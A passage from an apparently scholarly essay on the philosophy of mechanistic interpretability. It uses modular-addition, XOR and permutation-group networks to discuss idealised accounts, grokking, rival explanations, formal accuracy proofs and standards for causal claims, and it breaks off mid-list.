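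Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour causes over logical derivation. They treat the ur-explanation as a fact and the researcher's account as a representation. Their four conditions concern accuracy and completeness, but they object to the trace because people can't understand it.

For someone testing an account of a network, the debate is close to being about words, because both sides would run the same experiments, though Wright and van Eck insist that it is about more than that. The two views do differ on a network that nobody can understand. Craver would say that its behaviour has an explanation which people will never grasp, whereas on Bechtel's view there is no explanation until someone can represent the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts that a network uses and humans can't understand "alien concepts". They conjecture that few of these matter to what networks do, but leave the arguments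 to future work.

### What each view implies for an idealised account

Accounts of networks nearly always simplify. Suppose training has left the small network from earlier with weights of 1.02 and −0.97 instead of 1 and −1. An input of 3 gives 3.06, and −3 gives 2.91. A researcher reports that one neuron passes on positive numbers, the other passes on negative numbers with the sign removed, and the last stage adds the two outputs. That account predicts 3 in both cases, so it is off by 2 or 3 percent.

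Craver's answer about models that treat an axon as a perfect cylinder also applies here. The simplified account conveys something true about the explanation, namely the division of work between the two neurons, which is easier to see without the decimals. But it is not a true representation of the explanation, which includes the uneven weights.

On Bechtel's view, the simplified account is itself the explanation and need only be good enough for its purpose. It also meets both kinds of standard, since it gets the two neurons right and is easy to follow. The squaring account gets the neurons wrong and a full trace of a large network is unreadable, so neither meets both.

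Wright and van Eck see the simplification as part of the account's value. Training the network again from a different starting point might give weights of 0.99 and −1.01, and the same account would cover both networks, while a precise description of one would not cover the other.

The simplified account has a high degree of explanatory faithfulness under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, but the definition sets no threshold for how much is enough. An error of 3 percent is harmless for most purposes, but it would be serious for someone checking whether the network treats positive and negative numbers alike. According to the account it does, but the network actually gives 3 a larger value than −3.

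## A small network that does modular addition: nearly every step known

The absolute-value network in the last section had two neurons, so anyone could check an account of it by hand. One of the best understood networks that learned a task from examples does modular addition. To add two whole numbers *modulo* p, you add them and keep only the remainder after dividing by p, so 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1. Hours on a clock face add modulo 12, which is why three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

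Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add modulo 113, a prime number. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and they trained it on 30 percent of them. The network is a one-layer *transformer*, a tiny relative of the networks behind chatbots, with about 226,000 weights. It processes a question in four stages:

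- A lookup table, the *embedding*, turns each of the two numbers into a list of 128 numbers.
- Four *attention heads* copy information from both lists into one place. Each head computes how much weight to give each list.
- A layer of 512 neurons takes weighted sums of the result and replaces negative totals with zero.
- A last set of weights turns the neurons' activations into 113 scores, one for each possible answer, and the highest score wins.

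After training, the network got nearly all of the other 70 percent right, so it had not merely stored answers.

### Adding by turning

The algorithm that Nanda's group found represents numbers as points on a circle and adds them by rotation. For addition modulo 7, neighbouring numbers are 360 ÷ 7 = 51.4 degrees apart, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1. Adding these angles gives 411.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the position of 1.

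The embedding holds the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the point's horizontal and vertical positions on the circle. To get the cosine and sine of the combined angle, the network has to multiply. If w is the angle between neighbours, the school formulas are

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

For 3 and 5, the cosine is (−0.901) × (−0.223) − 0.434 × (−0.975) ≈ 0.62, and the sine is 0.434 × (−0.223) + (−0.901) × (−0.975) ≈ 0.78. Those are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees.

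The network then scores every candidate answer c with

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) × cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) × sin(wc)

Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c, they can be weights. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the rest.

One circle gives a narrow lead, so the network uses several. At frequency 2, each number sits two places further round than the one before it, and at frequency 3, three places. These are the scores for 3 + 5 modulo 7:

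| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequencies 1 and 2 added | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |
| Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 added | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The lead over the next best answer grows from 0.38 to 1.6 to 3.5, because only the right answer gets the top score on every circle. With 113 numbers, a single circle is much worse at separating the right answer from the others. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one place short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If the network's five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the wrong one about 1.4.

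### Waves in the weights, and what happens without them

A list of 113 numbers can contain waves of 56 frequencies, and a random list contains some of each. Nanda and colleagues found that the trained embedding contains substantial amounts of only six, and that the later stages use five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The last set of weights consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine wave at each of those frequencies. Each pattern reads one combination of the 512 activations. For the cosine at frequency 14, that combination is close to

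44.6 × cos(wa) × cos(wb) − 43.6 × sin(wa) × sin(wb)

or about 44 × cos(w(a + b)), as the algorithm requires. Across the ten combinations, the formulas account for 93 to 98 percent of the variation between questions.

These are only correlations, so the researchers also intervened on the network. They measured the *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over questions. A blind guess among 113 answers has a loss of 4.73, and the trained network's loss on unseen questions was 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. Blocking only the ten combinations in the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

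Keeping only the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent. The account therefore omits something the network does, but the omitted part makes the answers slightly worse. This puts the account in a better position than most idealised accounts, although anyone who wants to explain the network's remaining errors would have to study the part it leaves out.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31. So the steps are the same in each network, but a list of the frequencies describes only one of them.

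### The step called "multiply"

Ordinary weights multiply an activation by a fixed number, but the formulas for the combined angle multiply two quantities that both change with the question, such as cos(wa) and cos(wb).

Attention heads can make such products because a head multiplies what it copies by an amount that also depends on the question. Nanda and colleagues found two of the four heads doing this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two heads only make the waves larger, so the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 had to come from the neurons.

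A neuron that squared its input would easily produce the right products, since (x + y)² contains the term 2xy. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives explicit cosine weights that let a network solve the task. But the neurons in this transformer only replace negative totals with zero. The 2023 analysis of this transformer showed that the right products are present after the neurons, but not how the neurons produce them, so "multiply" was a filler term for this step.

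### Averaging instead of multiplying

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention heads to always give both inputs equal weight, so the heads could not multiply. The network still learned to add modulo 59, but with a different algorithm. They called this algorithm the *pizza*, because it uses the inside of the circle as well as the rim, and the rotation algorithm the *clock*.

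In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the average lies at 205.7 degrees, halfway between 154.3 and 257.1, and 0.62 of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling the angle gives 411.4 degrees, which is again the position of 1. The doubling matters because 0 and 1 also add up to 1, but their average lies at 25.7 degrees, exactly opposite the average of 3 and 5, so the two angles coincide only after doubling.

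The score for answer c is now

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The pizza algorithm's score is the clock's score times the distance from the centre of the circle to the average of the two numbers' positions. This distance makes the algorithm unreliable when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the exact centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Using several circles also helps with this problem, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong's group kept only one circle, the network got 32.8 percent of questions right, and with three it got 91.4 percent.

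When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula explained 75 percent. In a network with ordinary attention, the score for the right answer did not depend on a − b in this way, and they classified that network as a clock.

They established that the neurons double the angle by running every possible input. That confirms the step without explaining it.

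### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained the doubling in pizza networks like Zhong's. They found that each neuron mostly handles one frequency and has a preferred direction on that frequency's circle. It activates most strongly when the average point lies in that direction, and its output weights favour the answer at twice the preferred angle.

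Five neurons are enough to see why this works. Suppose their preferred directions are 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between its direction and that of the average point, or zero if the cosine is negative. (The distance from the centre scales all of them equally, so it can wait.) For 3 and 5, with the average at 205.7 degrees, three neurons are active:

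| Preferred direction | Activation | Direction it favours in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 144° | 0.47 | 288° |
| 216° | 0.98 | 72° |
| 288° | 0.13 | 216° |

Adding the three contributions as arrows gives an arrow at about 50 degrees. The right answer, 1, is at 51.4 degrees, and its neighbours are at 0 and 102.9, so the network would output 1. No neuron has multiplied anything that depends on a by anything that depends on b.

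With many neurons, the sum approaches an integral, the area under a curve. If φ is a neuron's preferred direction and runs once round the circle, then

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 − φ)) × cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ × cos(w(a + b − c))

Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate an area. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, their total differed from the true area by 3 to 5 percent.

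They also asked how much the account could guarantee from the weights alone, without running every input, like the compact proofs described earlier. The guaranteed limits on the error were between 48 and 70 percent. This is far better than no guarantee but much higher than the actual error, because gaps and overlaps between rectangles partly cancel and nobody had an efficient way to account for this.

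The preferred directions are not very evenly spaced, either. In one group of neurons, the gaps averaged 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049. The mean and standard deviation would be about equal if the directions were scattered at random, so this spacing is only slightly more regular than chance. Random spacing may be good enough, though, because *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that neurons of this kind with random angles add correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as their number grows.

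Yip's group trained 151 networks, and 100 of them fit the basic pattern, in which each neuron reads and writes at a single frequency. In those 100, the measured errors were below 10 percent for 82 percent of the frequencies.

The main network uses the pizza algorithm, even though the *clock* formula fits its scores better overall, explaining 98 percent of the variation against 86 for the pizza formula. The clock formula fits better because the neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which adds to the right answer's score where the pizza algorithm is weak. A researcher who looked only at the outputs would have named the clock algorithm, giving an account that matched the network's behaviour but got the steps wrong.

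### One algorithm or several?

This casts doubt on the original classification, since clock-like scores are poor evidence that a network follows the clock's steps. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the totals entering the neurons of Zhong's published clock network. Within the frequency group they examined, more than 99 percent of the variation lay on the flat disc that averaging produces. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

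If they are right, "multiply" was wrong for the ordinary-attention networks, not just incomplete, because those networks do not take that step. However, their experiments used addition modulo 59, so they did not include the original network, where two heads did produce products. The products found in that network's neurons also fit either algorithm, because Nanda's group measured the neurons after negative totals had been set to zero, and Yip's integral shows that this operation can produce the same products from a plain sum.

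*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a description that covers all the variants. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a method for finding a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the number down to a class, and 10 is the only number below 91 in both classes.

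A prime modulus such as 113 has no exact classes of this kind. McCracken et al. show that each first-layer neuron is active for a set of numbers that lie near each other on its circle, which they call an *approximate coset*. One neuron's set leaves many possible answers, but combining sets from several frequencies leaves only one.

Their theorem gives the number of frequencies this takes. For a modulus n, suppose we want at least an even chance that m random frequencies put the right answer ahead of every other by at least 0.1 × m. Then it is enough that

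m > 2 × ln(n) ÷ (ln(π ÷ 0.1) − 1)

For n = 113 this gives 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. The trained networks used three to five. For a modulus ten times larger, six are enough.

McCracken and colleagues tested the description on networks with one to four layers. They could replace the first-layer neurons with pure waves and keep perfect accuracy in a wide range of these networks. When the modulus was 66, which does have exact classes, every kind of network they tried favoured frequencies that match those classes. They could not explain why networks with a trained embedding or extra layers use a handful of frequencies while simpler ones use every frequency available.

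The common description is useful because details that differ between systems can't explain what the systems share, as Ross argued in defence of FitzHugh's simplified neuron. But clock and pizza networks would both fit this description, so we also need to know whether a given network averages or multiplies to predict whether it will have trouble with nearly opposite numbers.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail for a simpler network, which has no attention and adds modulo 23. Its 512 neurons cover all 11 frequencies, and their preferred directions are spread nearly evenly. Again, each neuron's output angle is twice its input angle. Each neuron's signal is noisy, but the noise cancels when the signals are added, much as errors cancel in a majority vote.

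He and colleagues also explain how a neuron comes to have its frequency. Every neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. The one that starts strongest, with its input and output angles closest to the doubled relation, grows fastest and crowds out the others. Their main proofs cover neurons that square their input, and their evidence for ordinary neurons is mostly experimental. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports a related method in a network that generates images, where periodic features combine through the same trigonometric formulas.

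### Why the network learns the rule so late

A complete account of the trained network would still not explain why it improved so late in training. Nanda and colleagues' network had memorised its training examples within about 1,400 *epochs*, or passes through the data, but it got most other questions wrong. Around epoch 10,000, its accuracy on unseen questions rose sharply to nearly 100 percent. Alethea Power and colleagues, who reported this pattern in 2022, called it *grokking*.

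Once the researchers knew the final frequencies, they could look for them in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. Their *restricted loss* keeps only the five frequencies, to measure how well the new method works by itself. Their *excluded loss* removes those five, to measure how well the network still does on its training examples. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network was already shifting to the new method although the test loss hardly changed. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised solution faded.

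These measures show that the sudden jump has a gradual cause. They could not have predicted when the jump would happen, because they depend on the final frequencies, which nobody knows in advance. Nanda's group say they have no general way to forecast such a jump.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why the network shifts from memorising to the general rule. Training rewards high scores for right answers, even after every training answer is right. In these experiments it also includes *weight decay*, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces high scores with small weights. Suppose that, to reach the same scores, the squared weights summed to 100 for memorising and 36 for the general rule. Training could then keep the scores and reduce the penalty by moving from the memorising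 circuit to the general one.

The delay occurs only if the general circuit forms more slowly. In a simple simulation, Varma and colleagues got late generalisation when this circuit was both slower and more efficient. The circuit never took over when they made it less efficient, and there was no delay when they made it equally fast.

Their theory also says something about the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, which costs weight, while a general rule covers new examples for free. Below some critical number of examples, memorising should therefore be cheaper. This led to predictions that they tested:

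- They trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough data to learn the rule. With more examples, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same score, and the others did not.
- They took a network that had learned the rule and continued training it on a small part of the data. Its accuracy on the rest collapsed once that part was small enough, at a threshold that didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay. They call this *ungrokking*.
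- They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly above the estimated critical number. At least six showed *semi-grokking*, a late rise to middling accuracy.

Ungrokking is the most impressive result because it was new and the theory implied it. Semi-grokking is weaker support because the theory allowed it but didn't require it, and many of the runs might have changed again with longer training.

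However, networks sometimes generalise late without weight decay. Nanda's group never saw this in their modular-arithmetic networks unless they used another form of regularisation. But *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which a network learned modular addition in this way while its weights grew, and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same for other modular tasks. Late generalisation therefore does not require shrinking weights. Varma's group had already conceded that their explanation was incomplete here, and guessed that ordinary training has a weaker bias in the same direction as weight decay.

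Direct tests show that weight decay makes a difference. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), 20 percent of small networks learned to add modulo 10 with no weight decay, 27 percent with a little, 90 percent with ten times as much, and none after another tenfold increase. Weight decay is therefore a cause in Woodward's sense, though it helps only over part of its range.

How it works is less clear. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) raises the possibility that the network finds the rule first and can then work with smaller weights. It also suggests that small weights may speed up the learning of new features by making each training update relatively larger. When the researchers kept rescaling networks' weights to a fixed size, the networks generalised quickly and consistently. This may be compatible with the efficiency account, because the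 size of the updates could determine how soon a circuit forms while efficiency determines which circuit the network ends up using. As of November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still used efficiency to explain the competition between memorising and generalising.

### Is efficiency real?

These experiments are a further reason to doubt Ayonrinde and Jaburi's verdict that the efficiency account is non-ontic. Varma's group measured efficiency from the size of the weights and the scores those weights produced, both of which are numbers in the network. Before taking the measurements, the group also predicted how they would change with more data.

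A better reason for doubt is that Varma's group identified the memorising circuit only by what it does, whereas Nanda's group found the general circuit in the weights and could disable it. Varma's group measured the memorising circuit's efficiency in networks trained only on random answers, and assumed that all the weights in those networks served memorisation. In a network that is changing from one method to the other, the same weight may serve both, and their experiments don't show how to divide it between them. By Craver's tests, the general circuit is a real part, while the memorising circuit is closer to the particles that Hodgkin and Huxley imagined in the nerve membrane.

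The verdict is therefore unfair to efficiency, but it has some force against one of the things said to be efficient. Explanatory faithfulness can't settle the matter, because it compares an account with a network's activations layer by layer, and this account describes how the weights change over thousands of epochs. The account's steps are also incomplete, because the delay depends on the general circuit forming more slowly than the memorising one, and Varma's group leave the reason for that as an open puzzle.

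## Tiny logic networks and permutation networks: several accounts fit

Researchers could tell the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm because they looked inside the network as well as at its outputs. But several accounts can also pass tests of a network's insides. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how often this happens by training networks small enough for a computer to search almost exhaustively. They call an explanation *identifiable* if no rival explanation passes the same tests. The term comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible value for it.

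Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"). It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Between the inputs and the output are two layers of three neurons each. The researchers tried both strategies that are used on larger networks.

One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Researchers first look for circuits that still compute XOR perfectly after they delete the rest of the network. They then try to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading passes if some cut-off separates each neuron's activations when its gate should output 1 from those when it should output 0. The network contained 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or more than 45,000 accounts in total.

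The other strategy is to choose an algorithm and then locate it in the network. The researchers write XOR as a combination of simpler gates and look for neurons that hold the intermediate results. They then replace a neuron's activation with the one it has on another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps that match the prediction is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 ways of placing them in it, including some for each algorithm, that matched the prediction on every swap.

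### Two accounts of one XOR network

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how rival accounts can fit the same network. The first neuron adds the two inputs. The second adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then subtracts twice the second activation from the first, and we count any result above 0.5 as a 1.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Result |
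|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose two researchers, Anna and Ben, agree that the first neuron is on when at least one input is 1, and that the second is on when both inputs are 1. Anna thinks the network outputs 1 when the first neuron is on and the second is off. Ben thinks it outputs 1 when exactly one of the two neurons is on. Both predict the correct output for every input, because their accounts differ only when the second neuron is on and the first is off, which no input produces.

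An intervention can produce it. If we run the network on 1, 1 and replace the first neuron's activation with the 0 from the top row, the result is 0 − 2 × 1 = −2, which counts as 0. Anna predicted 0 and Ben predicted 1, so Ben's account is wrong.

The circuit-first test has no such intervention, which inflates its counts. For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit. Only six differ on whether some neuron is on or off for an actual input. The other differences are like the one between Anna and Ben.

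The six remaining readings differ on what a neuron's activation means. One neuron, for example, has its lowest activation when both inputs are 1, a higher one when both are 0, and its highest when they differ. With a low cut-off, the neuron stands for "not both", and with a high one it stands for "the inputs differ". The test doesn't distinguish between these cut-offs, and the network applies no cut-off at that point because it passes on the activation as a number.

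The algorithm-first test uses interventions, but four of 56 ways to write XOR still passed as accounts of this network. Two of these are the same account in different words. In one, a neuron is on when at least one input is 1, and in the other, the same neuron is off when neither input is 1. Location is a more serious problem, because either of two neurons could fill this role and pass every swap.

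So the totals exaggerate the disagreement, but removing the duplicates would still leave more than one account. The number of accounts also grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues went from two neurons per layer to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, though only up to about four gates. In a larger network that tells a handwritten 0 from a handwritten 1, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits, and nobody can do such a count for a whole language model.

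### Networks that combine permutations

Two research teams had the same problem with a harder task. A *permutation* is a rearrangement of items, and doing one after another gives a third. The order matters. Swapping the first two cards of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but making the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. Permutations form a *group*, which means roughly that we can combine any two and undo any one. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs to combine. The networks in this dispute have one hidden layer, take in two permutations and score all 120 possible answers.

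*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained these networks with *representations*. A representation gives each permutation a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The easiest representation to picture for five items uses 5 × 5 matrices of zeros, with a single 1 in each column to show where that item goes. The networks mostly use a 4 × 4 version, which leaves out a part that is the same for every permutation. They also use a single number, which is +1 if a permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

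According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network works in three steps:

- It looks up the matrices for the two input permutations.
- It multiplies them, which gives the matrix of the right answer.
- For each candidate answer, it multiplies this by the matrix that undoes the candidate, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal.

Undoing the right answer puts every item back where it started. In the 5 × 5 version, the diagonal adds up to the number of items back in place, which is 5 for the right answer. For a wrong answer it is at most 3, because no permutation moves only one item. The diagonal in the 4 × 4 version always adds up to one less, so the right answer scores 4 and wrong answers score at most 2.

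This generalises the clock algorithm, in which the matrices are rotations. Chughtai and colleagues supported it with ablations. In most of the neurons, the matrix of the combined permutation accounted for only 11 percent of the variation in activations, but removing it raised the network's loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing at random. Removing the parts that depend on only one input made no difference.

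Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on the same task but reached a different conclusion. They noticed that a typical neuron sorts permutations into a few sets and treats the members of each set alike. For example, 24 of the 120 permutations leave item 1 in place. These form a *subgroup*, because combining any two of them gives another that leaves item 1 in place. The other 96 fall into four sets of 24, according to where they send item 1, and all five sets are called *cosets* of the subgroup.

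A network can calculate with cosets by using, for example, a neuron that helps detect whether the combined permutation sends item 1 to place 5. Places 1 to 5 have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron takes the value of the place where the first permutation sends item 1 and subtracts the value of the place whose contents the second permutation moves to place 5. If these are the same place, the difference is zero and item 1 ends up in place 5.

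Suppose instead that the first permutation sends item 1 to place 3, and the second moves the contents of place 2 to place 5. The total is 0 − 2 = −2. The neuron replaces this with zero, so its output alone doesn't distinguish this case from one where item 1 ends up in place 5. A partner neuron with the signs reversed outputs 2. Both neurons output zero only if item 1 ends up in place 5. With 25 such detectors, one for each item and place, the network can identify the combined permutation.

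Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Removing the neurons with no coset pattern left the accuracy of 126 of them unchanged. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution to the neurons reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both made no difference. Letting neurons pass on the size of a negative total, instead of replacing it with zero, reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, as we would expect if each neuron could now do the job of two. Stander and colleagues say the matrix account doesn't predict this, and they found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, apart from the +1 and −1.

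Chughtai and colleagues had also pointed out that the network's scores resemble the diagonal totals. But the diagonal total depends only on how many items a candidate sends to the right place. A network that counts shared cosets would produce the same pattern, so the scores cannot show which account is right.

### Proofs that bound a network's accuracy

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. It is easiest to picture with four items, where every permutation corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron that rearranges its corners. For five items, the equivalent shape has five corners and lies in four dimensions. Each neuron deals with a pair of corners, one for each input permutation, and there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. All the neurons in a set measure the corners' positions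 along the same direction.

Both earlier descriptions are true of such neurons. Each neuron stays within a single representation and responds the same way to permutations that send its corner to the same place, and these permutations form a coset. The earlier accounts did not explain how the neurons fit together. When all 25 pairs are present and share one direction, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer.

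The new account also explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, who had found that networks learn one 4 × 4 representation much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest suitable shape has 5 corners for the common representation and 10 for the rare one, so a full set takes 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

They then tested the coset account and their own with compact proofs, the method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi later favoured. A program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the next highest. It also calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points in the ideal network. If the differences can reduce that lead by at most 6 points, the real network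 must get the question right. If they could reduce it by 12, the network may still be right, but the proof can't guarantee it. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of questions with a guaranteed right answer.

On 100 networks trained on five items, the coset account never guaranteed an accuracy above zero, while the new account guaranteed at least 95 percent for 45 of them. Computing the new account's guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every question. It was faster because the account is symmetric, so finding the ideal network's lead on one question gives its lead on all of them.

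For about half of the networks, even the new account guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks were in fact different. Some had neurons that didn't share a direction, and others were missing some of the pairs. Among the 55 networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent.

Ablations and swaps had not revealed this. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be correct, and the results supported the same conclusion as before. Such interventions can show that an account makes a false prediction, but not whether it contains enough to produce the right answers. A proof does test this, because it must cover the worst case for anything the account leaves open. For example, the coset account specifies when a neuron's total is zero, but not how large it is otherwise. If the nonzero totals were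 often close to zero, the network would make many mistakes.

A guarantee of zero doesn't refute an account, though, since someone might find a better way to turn the account into a proof. A high guarantee also doesn't show that an account is the only one that works. Wu and colleagues treat interventions and proofs as complementary tests, which seems right, because interventions are better at exposing a false account and proofs at showing that an account is nearly complete.

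There is now some theory about why these networks develop their structure. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that training drives each neuron towards a single representation, where its weights take an especially simple form that matches the neurons in Wu's account. Their theorem holds for every finite group, but it assumes that neurons square their totals and that training covers every possible question, and neither was true of the networks in the dispute.

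### A complicated enough mapping fits any algorithm

A convenient translation between activations and variables made the false squaring account match the absolute-value network at every step. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be as complicated as we like, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm for a task matches any network that does the task, even under interchange interventions.

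The conditions include that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for any given output, each layer has some activations that produce it. The first condition lets a complicated mapping work out the input from the activations. The mapping can then calculate what the algorithm would output after a swap and, because of the second condition, choose activations that make the network give that output. Since the mapping carries out the algorithm's computation, the network could just as well be a lookup table.

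Sutter and colleagues showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. In one of their tasks, a model must complete a sentence in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they tested picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. They tried to match it to language models with 31 to 410 million weights. A complicated mapping gave a perfect match even for models with random weights, which could not do the task.

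One mapping failed on names that were not in its training data, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a general variable in the network.

The results were more sensible with only *linear* mappings, which work by adding and scaling activations. In the largest model, the match then improved roughly as the model learned the task. But a linear mapping can find only what the network stores linearly, and there is good evidence that networks store some things differently. The dilemma in the title is that a strict limit on the mapping may hide a real variable, while a loose one lets in variables that aren't there.

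### Four ways to respond

Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility of accepting several accounts, as long as each one predicts what the network does and lets people change it. Physicists similarly accept two formulations of classical mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but always make the same predictions. Anna's and Ben's accounts, however, predict different results for one intervention. That difference matters to someone who plans to edit the network, though someone who will only give it ordinary inputs can reasonably ignore it.

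A dispute over patching concerned the same point. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and co-workers showed that a patch can have the expected effect by activating a dormant pathway, one the network doesn't normally use. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the network's behaviour. Both sides could be right, because activating a dormant pathway can be a good way to control a network even if that pathway plays no part in how the network usually works.

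Another response is to restrict which accounts and mappings are allowed. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear mappings where there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise some trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Two of their experiments would also make good routine checks, since a mapping should fail on an untrained network and should work on names that were not in its training data. Preferring the simplest account did not single out one explanation in Méloux's networks, and it is hard to justify rejecting a circuit only because it has one more neuron than another.

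A researcher can also require several kinds of evidence, as Perrin did for molecules. The permutation networks are the best argument for doing so, because the scores fitted two accounts, the interventions favoured one of them, and the proofs showed that the favoured account was incomplete.

The last response is to state what a causal claim assumes. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers on mechanistic interpretability should do this routinely, as economists do. For instance, a claim based on patching usually assumes that the circuit contains every pathway that matters, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the chosen measure of behaviour reflects the right thing. Lin and Liu want authors to list such assumptions, test at least one, and say how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

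Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a good test score as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so we can't infer from these figures how common the problem is. They again report no dedicated sections in a second check, of 30 papers, but this adds little because the people coding the papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would be unlikely to appear.

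Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further into what a causal claim should specify. It should name the exact quantity in question, the interventions that would measure it, and the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart. They illustrate this with a language model that refuses harmful requests, and distinguish three claims:

- Certain activations predict whether the model will refuse.
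- Changing those activations changes how often it refuses.
- On one particular occasion when the model complied, a given change would have made it refuse.

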